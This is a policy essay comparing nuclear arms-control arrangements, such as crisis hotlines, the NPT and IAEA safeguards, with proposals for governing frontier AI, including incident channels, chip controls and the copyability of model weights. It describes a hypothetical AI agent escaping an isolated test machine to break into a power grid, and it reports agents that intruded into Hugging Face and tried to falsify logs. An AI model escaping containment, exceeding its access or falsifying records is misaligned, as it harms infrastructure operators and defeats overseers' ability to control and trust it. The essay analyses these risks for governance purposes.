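The American National Security Commission on AI recommended a version of the 1972 agreement for autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has praised it as an example for AI, according to Ruhl. The annual review is probably the part most worth copying, because specialists could get used to discussing small incidents before a large one happens. But the admirals at those reviews could give orders to the captains they were discussing, while no American official has that authority over an AI company's engineers.

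### An agent in the power grid

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent overnight on a computer it believes is isolated. The agent gets out, takes over a server in Singapore, and uses it to enter the network of an electricity company in southern China, where it copies passwords and changes some settings. Nobody in the United States ordered this. The case resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

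The Chinese engineers probably notice first. They see somebody logging in from Singapore and working faster than a person could, but they can learn very little from that about who is responsible. The American company may notice hours later or not at all. Its records may also be unreliable, since VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs.

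The electricity company reports the intrusion to the Chinese authorities. The American company should tell Washington, but Al-Sayed describes American regulation as light and reporting as largely voluntary, and some of the 2026 intrusions came to light only because companies reported themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Otherwise an American official may first hear of the intrusion from Beijing and have to admit that Washington has no information about it. Nuclear weapons did not create this problem, because the government sending the message also owned the missile.

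Officials in Beijing then have to decide whom to call. Bessent negotiated the channel, but several American agencies share responsibility for AI and national security, including the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon. If Chinese officials suspect a deliberate attack on the grid, they may prefer to use a military line. Triolo expects dedicated technical staff at each end, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Technical staff could best explain a stray agent, but only someone with political authority could persuade a general to hold back, so the channel would need a quick way to pass messages between them.

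When Beijing does get through, its question gives something away, because it reveals which network was weak and how soon the Chinese detected the intruder. Washington, once it has found the company, could send a useful reply without describing how the model works:

- the servers and accounts that the agent used;
- when it escaped, and when the company shut it down;
- what task the company had set it, in a sentence;
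- whether the American government considers the intrusion accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The last item follows a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Jiang was one of the experts in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which BOL News describes in *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

How the agent got in is harder to share. If it exploited a flaw nobody knew about, an explanation would help China repair its grid but would also reveal a way into any American utility with the same equipment. American intelligence agencies may also have hidden access to Chinese networks, which engineers might find while searching for the agent. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

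Beijing would also need a reason to believe the reply, since a government that had ordered the attack would call it an accident too. Christopher LaRoche writes in a November article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in The Straits Times, that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

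Chinese engineers could check parts of the American message against their own records. If the agent's activity stops at the minute the company claims to have shut it down, Beijing learns that the Americans have found the right agent and can control it. But an intelligence agency could control its own tools just as well, so this does not prove the incident was an accident. A warning that arrives before the Chinese have noticed anything is better evidence, because an attacker would normally keep quiet. A history of accurate notices about minor incidents would also help. This is a good reason to practise early, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends in its call for "a habit of talking".

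Beijing must also decide how long to wait. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted five days, and an electricity company in a similar position might reasonably give Washington several hours. The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue considered a worse case, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and officials have only minutes to decide whether they are under attack. An automated defence might respond by itself, and the other country might then think it was under attack too. This is dangerous partly because American nuclear policy, as Al-Sayed reads it, allows for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

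Nobody could investigate a stray agent in minutes. The governments could instead agree that the side receiving a message will acknowledge it at once and report what it is doing to stop the agent, and can explain later. Beijing is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington, so both sides would need staff through the night.

If a Chinese company's AI agent entered an American power grid, officials in Washington might doubt that the company had acted without the Chinese government's knowledge. Or the operator might be a criminal in a third country, running the agent on a Chinese model that anyone can download. Beijing could then truthfully deny responsibility, although a Chinese company had made the model. The two governments would need to agree whether the developer, the operator or the owner of the server determines which government has to answer.

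### What counts as an incident?

The intrusion into the grid might not even qualify for notification. Triolo thinks that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's test, the Americans might not have to give notice until the power failed. Triolo's test would bring the warning earlier, but unless the governments set a threshold, as he recommends, it could produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them.

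A definition based on intrusions would leave out at least one incident that could have led to a clash between nuclear powers. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts CNN's reporting that the American military prepared to intercept the ship by force. No agent escaped and nobody broke into a computer. Reporting the incident to China would also have required the United States to admit an intelligence failure that China may not have known about.

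Sisson's list of potential incidents includes both deliberate attacks using AI and research accidents. A notification channel can do little about attacks by the governments themselves, since no government will announce its own operation. The victim could still use the channel to protest or ask questions.

The 1971 agreement addressed part of this problem by requiring notice of unexplained events that could create a risk of nuclear war, so it did not have to list every possible malfunction. An AI agreement could similarly require notice whenever an unexplained action by an AI system might look like an attack by a state. This would cover an incident in the power grid before it caused a blackout, and it would exclude most ordinary software failures. Officials would not need to agree on what "super intelligence" means, though they would still have to judge how an event looked to the other government.

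### Will anyone pick up?

Supporters of the channel argue that it would cost little and could prevent a disastrous misunderstanding. LaRoche calls an AI hotline "a step in the right direction". Ruhl argues that it would let the two governments cooperate without first settling their dispute over chips. He points to the military telephone link that the United States and China set up in 2008. In 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack, General Mark Milley reportedly used it to tell his counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl admits that most such messages are secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without them.

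He also admits that China has a history of ignoring crisis lines. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the equipment worked, but China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis lines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. A better connection would not change either attitude, but using the line regularly might.

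Al-Sayed mainly objects that a channel between governments could draw attention away from the companies. If diplomats can explain an intrusion as an unfortunate accident, the developer whose poor security caused it may escape blame. This is a good argument for domestic regulation but a weak one against the channel, which could not work properly without reports from companies.

Few experts expect the channel to lead to much more in the near future. McGuire thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow, partly because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An incident channel is no less useful if they are right.

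China's refusal to talk during the 2023 balloon incident may be a poor guide to how it would behave in an AI incident. China was the one with something to explain then, but American companies built the agents behind the intrusions that became public in 2026. If the next intrusion reaches a Chinese network, China will have good reason to answer a US call, and the US government will have to decide whether to admit what happened before China finds out.

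## Could a non-proliferation treaty and an inspection agency work for AI?

The NPT mainly restrains countries that have no nuclear weapons. An AI treaty modeled on it would bind countries such as Norway and Kenya, which have no frontier developers, and leave American and Chinese companies largely free. An inspection agency could avoid this fault, but only if governments gave it authority over the leading developers that the IAEA has never had over the nuclear powers. Twenty-two political leaders asked UN members in September 2026 to explore creating an international institution for AI, but the leaders of the United States and China were not among them.

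### The bargain of 1968

By the mid-1960s Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. The resulting treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers exactly the P5. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian nuclear material.

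In return, the countries without nuclear weapons may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from those that have the technology. The nuclear powers also promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but set no deadline. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons programme, writes in Asterisk that the two superpowers were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other when the Cold War ended.

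The treaty began with large gaps in its membership. France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had weapons programmes, also stayed out for many years. Almost every country has since joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty is said to have 190 or 191 members, depending on whether North Korea is counted.

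### Why so few countries built the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than officials once expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. He relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might acquire them within a decade. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, though South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. The other four, Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden, never built any. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since.

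Comparing the outcome with these forecasts makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Many forecasters assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one, but about two dozen countries now keep some of the necessary capability as a hedge without building one. Alarm about the spread of the bomb also helped produce the policies that kept the forecasts from coming true. Robichaud compares the early NPT to "a white picket fence" and attributes much of the outcome to other factors.

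Alliances probably explain why West Germany and Japan did not build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. But Sweden, which was neutral, also decided against building a bomb.

Controls on supply came later. After India's test, exporters agreed on a list of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These rules made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Pakistan built one anyway, and Robichaud thinks that any country willing to make the sacrifices would have succeeded, given time and luck. Israel went further and bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

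Robichaud suspects that a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons mattered even more. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty to keep their region free of them, which let each country reassure its neighbours. The effect of the norm is hard to separate from the other causes, since a government with a nuclear-armed protector risks little by disapproving of the bomb. Alliances, export controls and the memory of Hiroshima also supported the NPT. An AI treaty would have only the export controls, and the countries that run them would be using them against one of the treaty's most important members.

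### What the IAEA can and cannot do

Under a standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a government declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors confirm that none of the declared material has gone missing. The inspectors depend heavily on the declaration. In the 1990s the agency learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. By about 2023 some 140 states had accepted it, but the agency cannot impose it on the rest.

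When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council, but the agency cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It also cannot object when a government enriches uranium under safeguards, even if the same plant could later make fuel for a bomb. A country can therefore come very close to having a weapon without breaking the rules.

This system is a poor fit for frontier AI because the NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspection, but the IAEA does not inspect their weapons programmes. An AI agency with the same mandate could count chips in Brazil but would have no right to inspect a US company such as OpenAI.

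The other problem is that IAEA inspectors look only for diversion. Robichaud points out that AI safety experts worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that do not behave as their makers intended. OpenAI had not diverted any chips when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so an inspector who counted its chips before and after the attack would have found none missing.

| Nuclear arrangement | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difficulty |
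|---|---|---|
| Five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Countries whose companies train frontier models | No test explosion shows when a country qualifies |
| Everyone else renounces the bomb | Everyone else renounces frontier training | They would give up an economic asset as well as a weapon |
| The IAEA accounts for nuclear material | An agency accounts for advanced chips | The same chips run harmless and dangerous models |
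| Help with peaceful uses | Access to models, computing power or money | A country could take the help and then leave |
| A promise to pursue disarmament | The leading countries promise to limit their own models | The nuclear powers did little about their version for decades |
| Export controls by nuclear suppliers | Export controls on chips and the machines that make them | China is building its own chip industry |
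| Protection by a nuclear-armed ally | Services from an ally's AI | The ally can withdraw them |

### Are chips like enriched uranium?

The concentrated supply of chips makes it easier to track them in place of uranium, as Belfield proposes. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) said that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines that print their finest circuits. The United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the supply chain's total value. The essay in AI Frontiers expects competitors to catch up, and adds that export controls give the excluded countries a strong incentive to develop substitutes. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere.

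Who belongs to the cartel also matters. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the NPT and had its own reasons to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. China has been a main target of American chip controls, so once its factories can make enough good chips, it will have little reason to withhold them from countries that the United States has cut off.

Robichaud thinks outsiders can locate and observe the data centres used to train frontier models, but it is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. Highly enriched uranium has a few civilian uses, such as in research reactors, but a government with a large unexplained stock of it would arouse suspicion. A government can plausibly say that a large data centre serves hospitals, banks and schools, and this may be true.

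Chips also become obsolete, which helps anyone trying to control them. AI companies replace their chips after a few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so a country that loses its supply of new chips falls behind even if it keeps every chip it has. A country with enough plutonium for a bomb, by contrast, can keep it indefinitely, because plutonium-239, the kind used in bombs, has a half-life of 24,000 years.

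This advantage applies mostly at the frontier. According to AI Frontiers, countries will have far less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. Chip controls could then still delay a rival's most capable model but would do little about the dangers of somewhat weaker models.

O'Keefe admits that the comparison with uranium is imperfect, above all because AI chips have a much wider range of harmless and beneficial uses. Countries would therefore lose far more by going without them. Sweden gave up the bomb and kept its nuclear power stations, but a country that gave up large data centres might have to buy much of its software, research and defence from abroad.

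### Where the line would fall

The NPT's cut-off date worked because a nuclear test is unmistakable. If an AI treaty recognised every country that had trained a frontier model by the end of 2026, the United States and China would qualify. France could argue that it qualified through Mistral, its leading AI company, and Britain might cite Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American owner. This threshold would also go out of date quickly. As chips and algorithms improve, many more companies will be able to train a model that only a few could train in 2026, and countries would cross the threshold without special effort.

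Negotiators could instead raise the threshold as the most advanced AI systems improve. Countries below it would then have to promise to stay behind the leaders permanently, however much their own abilities improved. This would be a larger sacrifice than the NPT requires, since a country that gives up nuclear weapons can still develop every other technology.

The United States has already tried to draw such a line by itself. Its "AI diffusion rule" covered exports of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights, and divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions; China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy the chips at all; and most countries fell in between. The Trump administration planned to repeal the rule, which was to come into force in May 2025, and replace it with something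 simpler. The countries in the middle group had not agreed to their place in it. A treaty would need their signatures, so its drafters would have to offer them something.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is the most fully worked-out proposal for what that might be. It is named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the UN, which led to the founding of the IAEA. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules. They would deny non-members advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities.

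O'Keefe does not expect governments to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Instead, a central organisation would publish standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and therefore its supply of chips.

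The benefits could include cheap access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipient countries to lead in deciding which benefits would be attractive. He also warns that a country might accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Something similar happened with nuclear technology. The United States shared civilian facilities under Atoms for Peace, and according to Robichaud this trade helped many countries become physically able to make bomb fuel.

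Members could reduce this risk by offering access to models over the internet instead of supplying hardware, since they can cut off access but cannot easily get hardware back. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, similarly recommended that the American government give partners access to useful AI applications, partly so that they would feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. Such access is probably the closest equivalent in AI to the American promise to defend Japan.

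But a benefit is worth less to the country receiving it if the giver can withdraw it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, Fortune (2026) reported. A foreign government that had built its tax office or air defences around one of these models would have had reason to seek an alternative. O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen recipients but remain safe if one defects, and acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to design them.

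He acknowledges other weaknesses too. Nobody knows whether members could check compliance at an acceptable cost, and arms control bodies are often short of money. The plan also works best if private companies do most of the frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith, but a government that depended on a company's models for its defence would be tempted to regulate that company leniently.

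Paul Scharre, co-author of the study of military AI discussed earlier, has also proposed offering access in return for restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version of this bargain "NPT+". According to Hatz, it would let a limited number of actors have advanced AI, add rules on how they may use it, and share the benefits with the rest. The rules on use are an important addition because the NPT does not limit how the five nuclear powers may use their weapons. Hatz thinks monitoring might also be less intrusive under such a structure. That seems doubtful for the rules on use, since an outsider can more easily count a country's data centres than find out how its army uses AI.

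None of these plans is likely to get far without an understanding between Washington and Beijing. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. They expect no similar basis for an AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Part of that basis may already exist, since Bessent described the purpose of the May 2026 talks between Trump and Xi as keeping powerful models from non-state actors. An agreement limited to terrorists and criminals would avoid the quarrel over which countries may have frontier AI.

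### A general-purpose technology and a closed club

According to the AI Frontiers essay, the basic mistake is to treat AI as a weapon. The essay argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to the bomb, and that most of its uses will be commercial. Many things make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, including a supply of physics PhDs, but governments do not regulate physics degrees as they regulate weapons. The essay favors strengthening the bodies that already set standards for particular fields, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and warns that work on an "IAEA for AI" could take time and energy from this.

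O'Keefe's narrow scope answers part of the objection, since most AI would never come under the agreement. The essay also concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give whoever built it a lasting advantage. Having it or not could then matter much as it does with nuclear weapons, but the essay treats the idea as too vague and unproven to plan around. Many supporters of an agency expect superintelligence fairly soon, so their disagreement with the essay is largely about how AI will develop, which nuclear history cannot settle.

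The charge of inequality is harder to answer. A club of advanced countries that controls access to AI could create or deepen divisions between rich and poor, and critics have long said the same of the nuclear regime. Hatz attributes this worry to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who themselves favour a limited club. They and O'Keefe reply that the club would share the benefits. O'Keefe would also open membership to most states willing to keep the rules, but he concedes that some in the developing world think the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short.

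The NPT also made countries without the bomb safer from one another. Argentina and Brazil each benefited when the other gave up the option of a bomb. Brazil would gain much less from an Argentine promise not to train a frontier model, because few Brazilians fear one. They have more reason to worry about models from California or Hangzhou, which a treaty copied from the NPT would not restrict. To be worth signing, an AI treaty would have to set firm limits on the leading countries from the start, rather than repeat the open-ended promise to negotiate disarmament that the nuclear powers made in 1968.

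Robichaud makes the best case for beginning anyway. The nuclear rules were weak at first and took three decades to become reasonably strong, mainly in response to India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. He concludes that supporters of AI regulation should not despair if the first rules look weak. His account of the history is fair, but the bomb that inspectors were looking for in 1991 worked on much the same principles as the one of 1945. If an AI agency needed thirty years to become effective, it would spend those years trying to keep up with systems its founders had never seen.

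### An agency without a treaty

OpenAI's founders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". By June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work fell behind, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports their argument that no company or country could slow down alone.

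Governments followed in September, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the UN two days before the Security Council met on AI. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the 22 signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

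The signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The presidents of South Africa, which dismantled its own bombs, and Kazakhstan, which gave up the Soviet weapons left on its soil, also signed. Guterres welcomed the appeal and repeated the appeal's request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

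Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb said he too would prefer something like the IAEA, within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved, according to Enikos, a Greek news site. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 groups of major economies would take up the work, because they are smaller and more focused.

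The signatories of the appeal ask for some functions of an agency like the IAEA, but not for a treaty like the NPT. No country would renounce anything, and the signatories do not propose to deny chips to anyone. They also do not ask for a slowdown, and on this point OpenAI has asked for more than the governments have. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the capability thresholds undefined.

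Nuclear history partly supports this order. The IAEA opened eleven years before the NPT, and in the meantime it developed safeguards for particular reactors and shipments of fuel. An AI agency could similarly begin by testing models for governments that asked, and gain experience before anyone entrusted it with a treaty. But both superpowers belonged to the IAEA from the beginning, whereas neither the United States nor China has signed the appeal.

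Britain and France were also missing in September, though probably for different reasons. Britain preferred to work through the G20. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that countries such as France may have preferred leading their own initiative to joining someone else's.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would be too slow, because companies would carry on during years of negotiation. He says the European Union and the United States could instead enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions. Governments could do this while they negotiated, and an agency would need national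 laws to make companies cooperate. But the United States and China would each have to enforce their laws against their own most valuable AI companies.

France produced its own text on 9 November, after President Macron held a video meeting with about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads. The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promised better independent evaluation of the most advanced models and quicker warnings about serious incidents. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first six states to sign. Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan joined the discussion, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, but their countries were not among the six. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc,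 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text had no means of enforcement. Three of the four companies are American, so they have signed a French text that their own government has not.

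## What changes when the thing to be controlled can be copied?

Every treaty tool that works by taking something away is weaker for AI models than for uranium, because a company that hands over a model's weights still has the model. The recipient can also pass copies on to others. Governments keep some control over how many copies can run at once, because running a model takes chips.

### Rival and excludable goods

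Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is rival, while a recipe is non-rival because any number of bakers can follow it at once. Separately, a good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A secret recipe is non-rival but excludable until somebody publishes it. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to keep other boats away from them.

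| Ingredient | Rival? | Can the owner keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Yes | Yes, with guards and careful accounts |
| AI chips | Yes | Mostly, though smugglers move them and owners rent them out |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes |
| Staff time | Yes | Partly, since employees can change jobs |
| Unpublished weights and code | No | Yes, until somebody steals or leaks them |
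| Published weights and code | No | No |
| Ideas, such as training methods and bomb designs | No | Only while everyone who knows them keeps quiet |

The essay in AI Frontiers rests much of its case against the nuclear framework on excludability, which is whether others can be kept from using something. It also makes a point about rivalry, which is whether one person's use leaves less for others. It argues that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on finite materials. The difference matters for a treaty because better security can make a model's weights more excludable, but neither security nor law can make them rival. A single failure may therefore be enough to lose control of a model permanently.

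### A terabyte and 25 kilograms

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its developer stores each in one byte. The file is then 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, and a fast network link carries 10 gigabits a second, so sending the file takes

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second = 800 seconds,

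or about 13 minutes. The sender still has the model, and the copy is perfect. If everyone who had the file passed it to one new person every 800 seconds, 1,024 people would have it in less than two and a quarter hours.

The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. That is about a litre and a half of metal, which a thief could carry in a bag. But if a country with 100 kilograms gives 25 to an ally, it has enough left for three bombs instead of four. Moving the uranium between countries doesn't increase the total, which grows only when somebody enriches more.

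Real models are similar in size to the one in the example. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes in a compressed format, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Sending them over the same link would take about 21 minutes.

### What stays scarce

Kimi K3 fits on a few ordinary disks, but running it takes at least eight Nvidia GB300 processors. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a configuration with 64 or more chips. Mozilla concludes that most people who have the weights cannot run them, Tom's Hardware reports.

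Someone with *C* chips can run at most *C*/*k* copies at once if each copy needs *k* chips. A company with 64,000 suitable chips could run 8,000 copies at eight chips each, or 1,000 at 64 each. A criminal gang that rents eight chips could run one copy if it needs only eight. Each copy can serve many users at the same time, so the company's advantage is the total amount of work its copies can do.

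A shortage of chips matters most for uses that need scale, such as automating a country's research or watching its whole population. It gives much less protection against a thief who needs only one copy, because individual attacks can cost so little to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which an attempt to break into a simulated corporate network with a DeepSeek model cost two or three dollars in computing.

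### Counting, destroying, rolling back and punishing

A limit on warheads restricts a country because making more takes time and material. A government that declared one copy of an AI model could make a thousand on the day it left the treaty, so a limit on copies would not restrict it for long. Negotiators could limit the number of chips instead, which would restrict how much AI a country can run but not which models it has.

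Supervised destruction has a similar weakness, which governments have already encountered with nuclear secrets. Swiss investigators found electronic bomb designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked for A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist behind a black market in nuclear technology. The Swiss government destroyed the files with the IAEA watching, and announced this in 2008. Officials later found more copies in the federal prosecutors' own archive, even though the government controlled the building and wanted every copy gone. Inspectors who watched a rival delete its weights would learn only that one copy no longer existed. Watching the rival crush its chips would give them more confidence.

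Undoing a forbidden AI programme is also harder than undoing a nuclear one. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare the uranium in storage with the records of the plant that had enriched it. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in December 2003, and within weeks American aircraft were flying out its parts for uranium-enriching centrifuges. Scientists in both countries kept their knowledge, but they could not build a bomb with knowledge alone. A country that had trained a forbidden model could surrender its data centres and hide a copy of the model's weights on a disk. Once it had bought or rented enough chips to run the model, it could use it again without repeating the training.

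A hidden model would lose some of its strategic value as other countries' models improved. The danger of it helping somebody make a biological weapon would not decline in the same way unless defences against such weapons also improved.

Punishment can deter further leaks of a model's weights, but it cannot reverse a leak that has already happened. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, an early language model, only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not recover the ones people had already downloaded. Governments can lift sanctions on a nuclear violator in return for its uranium or centrifuges, but a country that has leaked a model has nothing equivalent to give back.

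A developer also loses its other controls when it publishes a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw it. Users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI therefore describes the risk from publishing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible.

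An agreement on AI would have to apply most of its controls before a model's release, by requiring tests and settling who may approve publication. Other governments could easily detect open violations of a ban on publishing certain weights, but only once the files were available.

### How quickly others catch up

Companies deliberately publish the weights of capable models, so capabilities spread even without theft. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing until somebody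 publishes a better open-weight model.

Open models are further behind in cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry and AISI used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has started to widen again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

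The gap between open and restricted models can look small. In Vals' tests, DeepSeek's open model achieved 73 percent of its objectives, against about 81 percent for an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. In the harder of two scenarios, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's achieved 27. These were simulations, and AISI notes that its own simulated networks lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

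A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more the leading models can do. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put that model at least four months behind the closed frontier, and probably six, but added that "the months are denser now" because progress is faster. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the public comparison suggests.

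The lag may grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months, because American rules have made it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips abroad and American companies have become better at protecting their models from imitation. Even with a nine-month lag, a treaty that bound only closed developers and did not cover Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, would only briefly delay public access to a dangerous capability.

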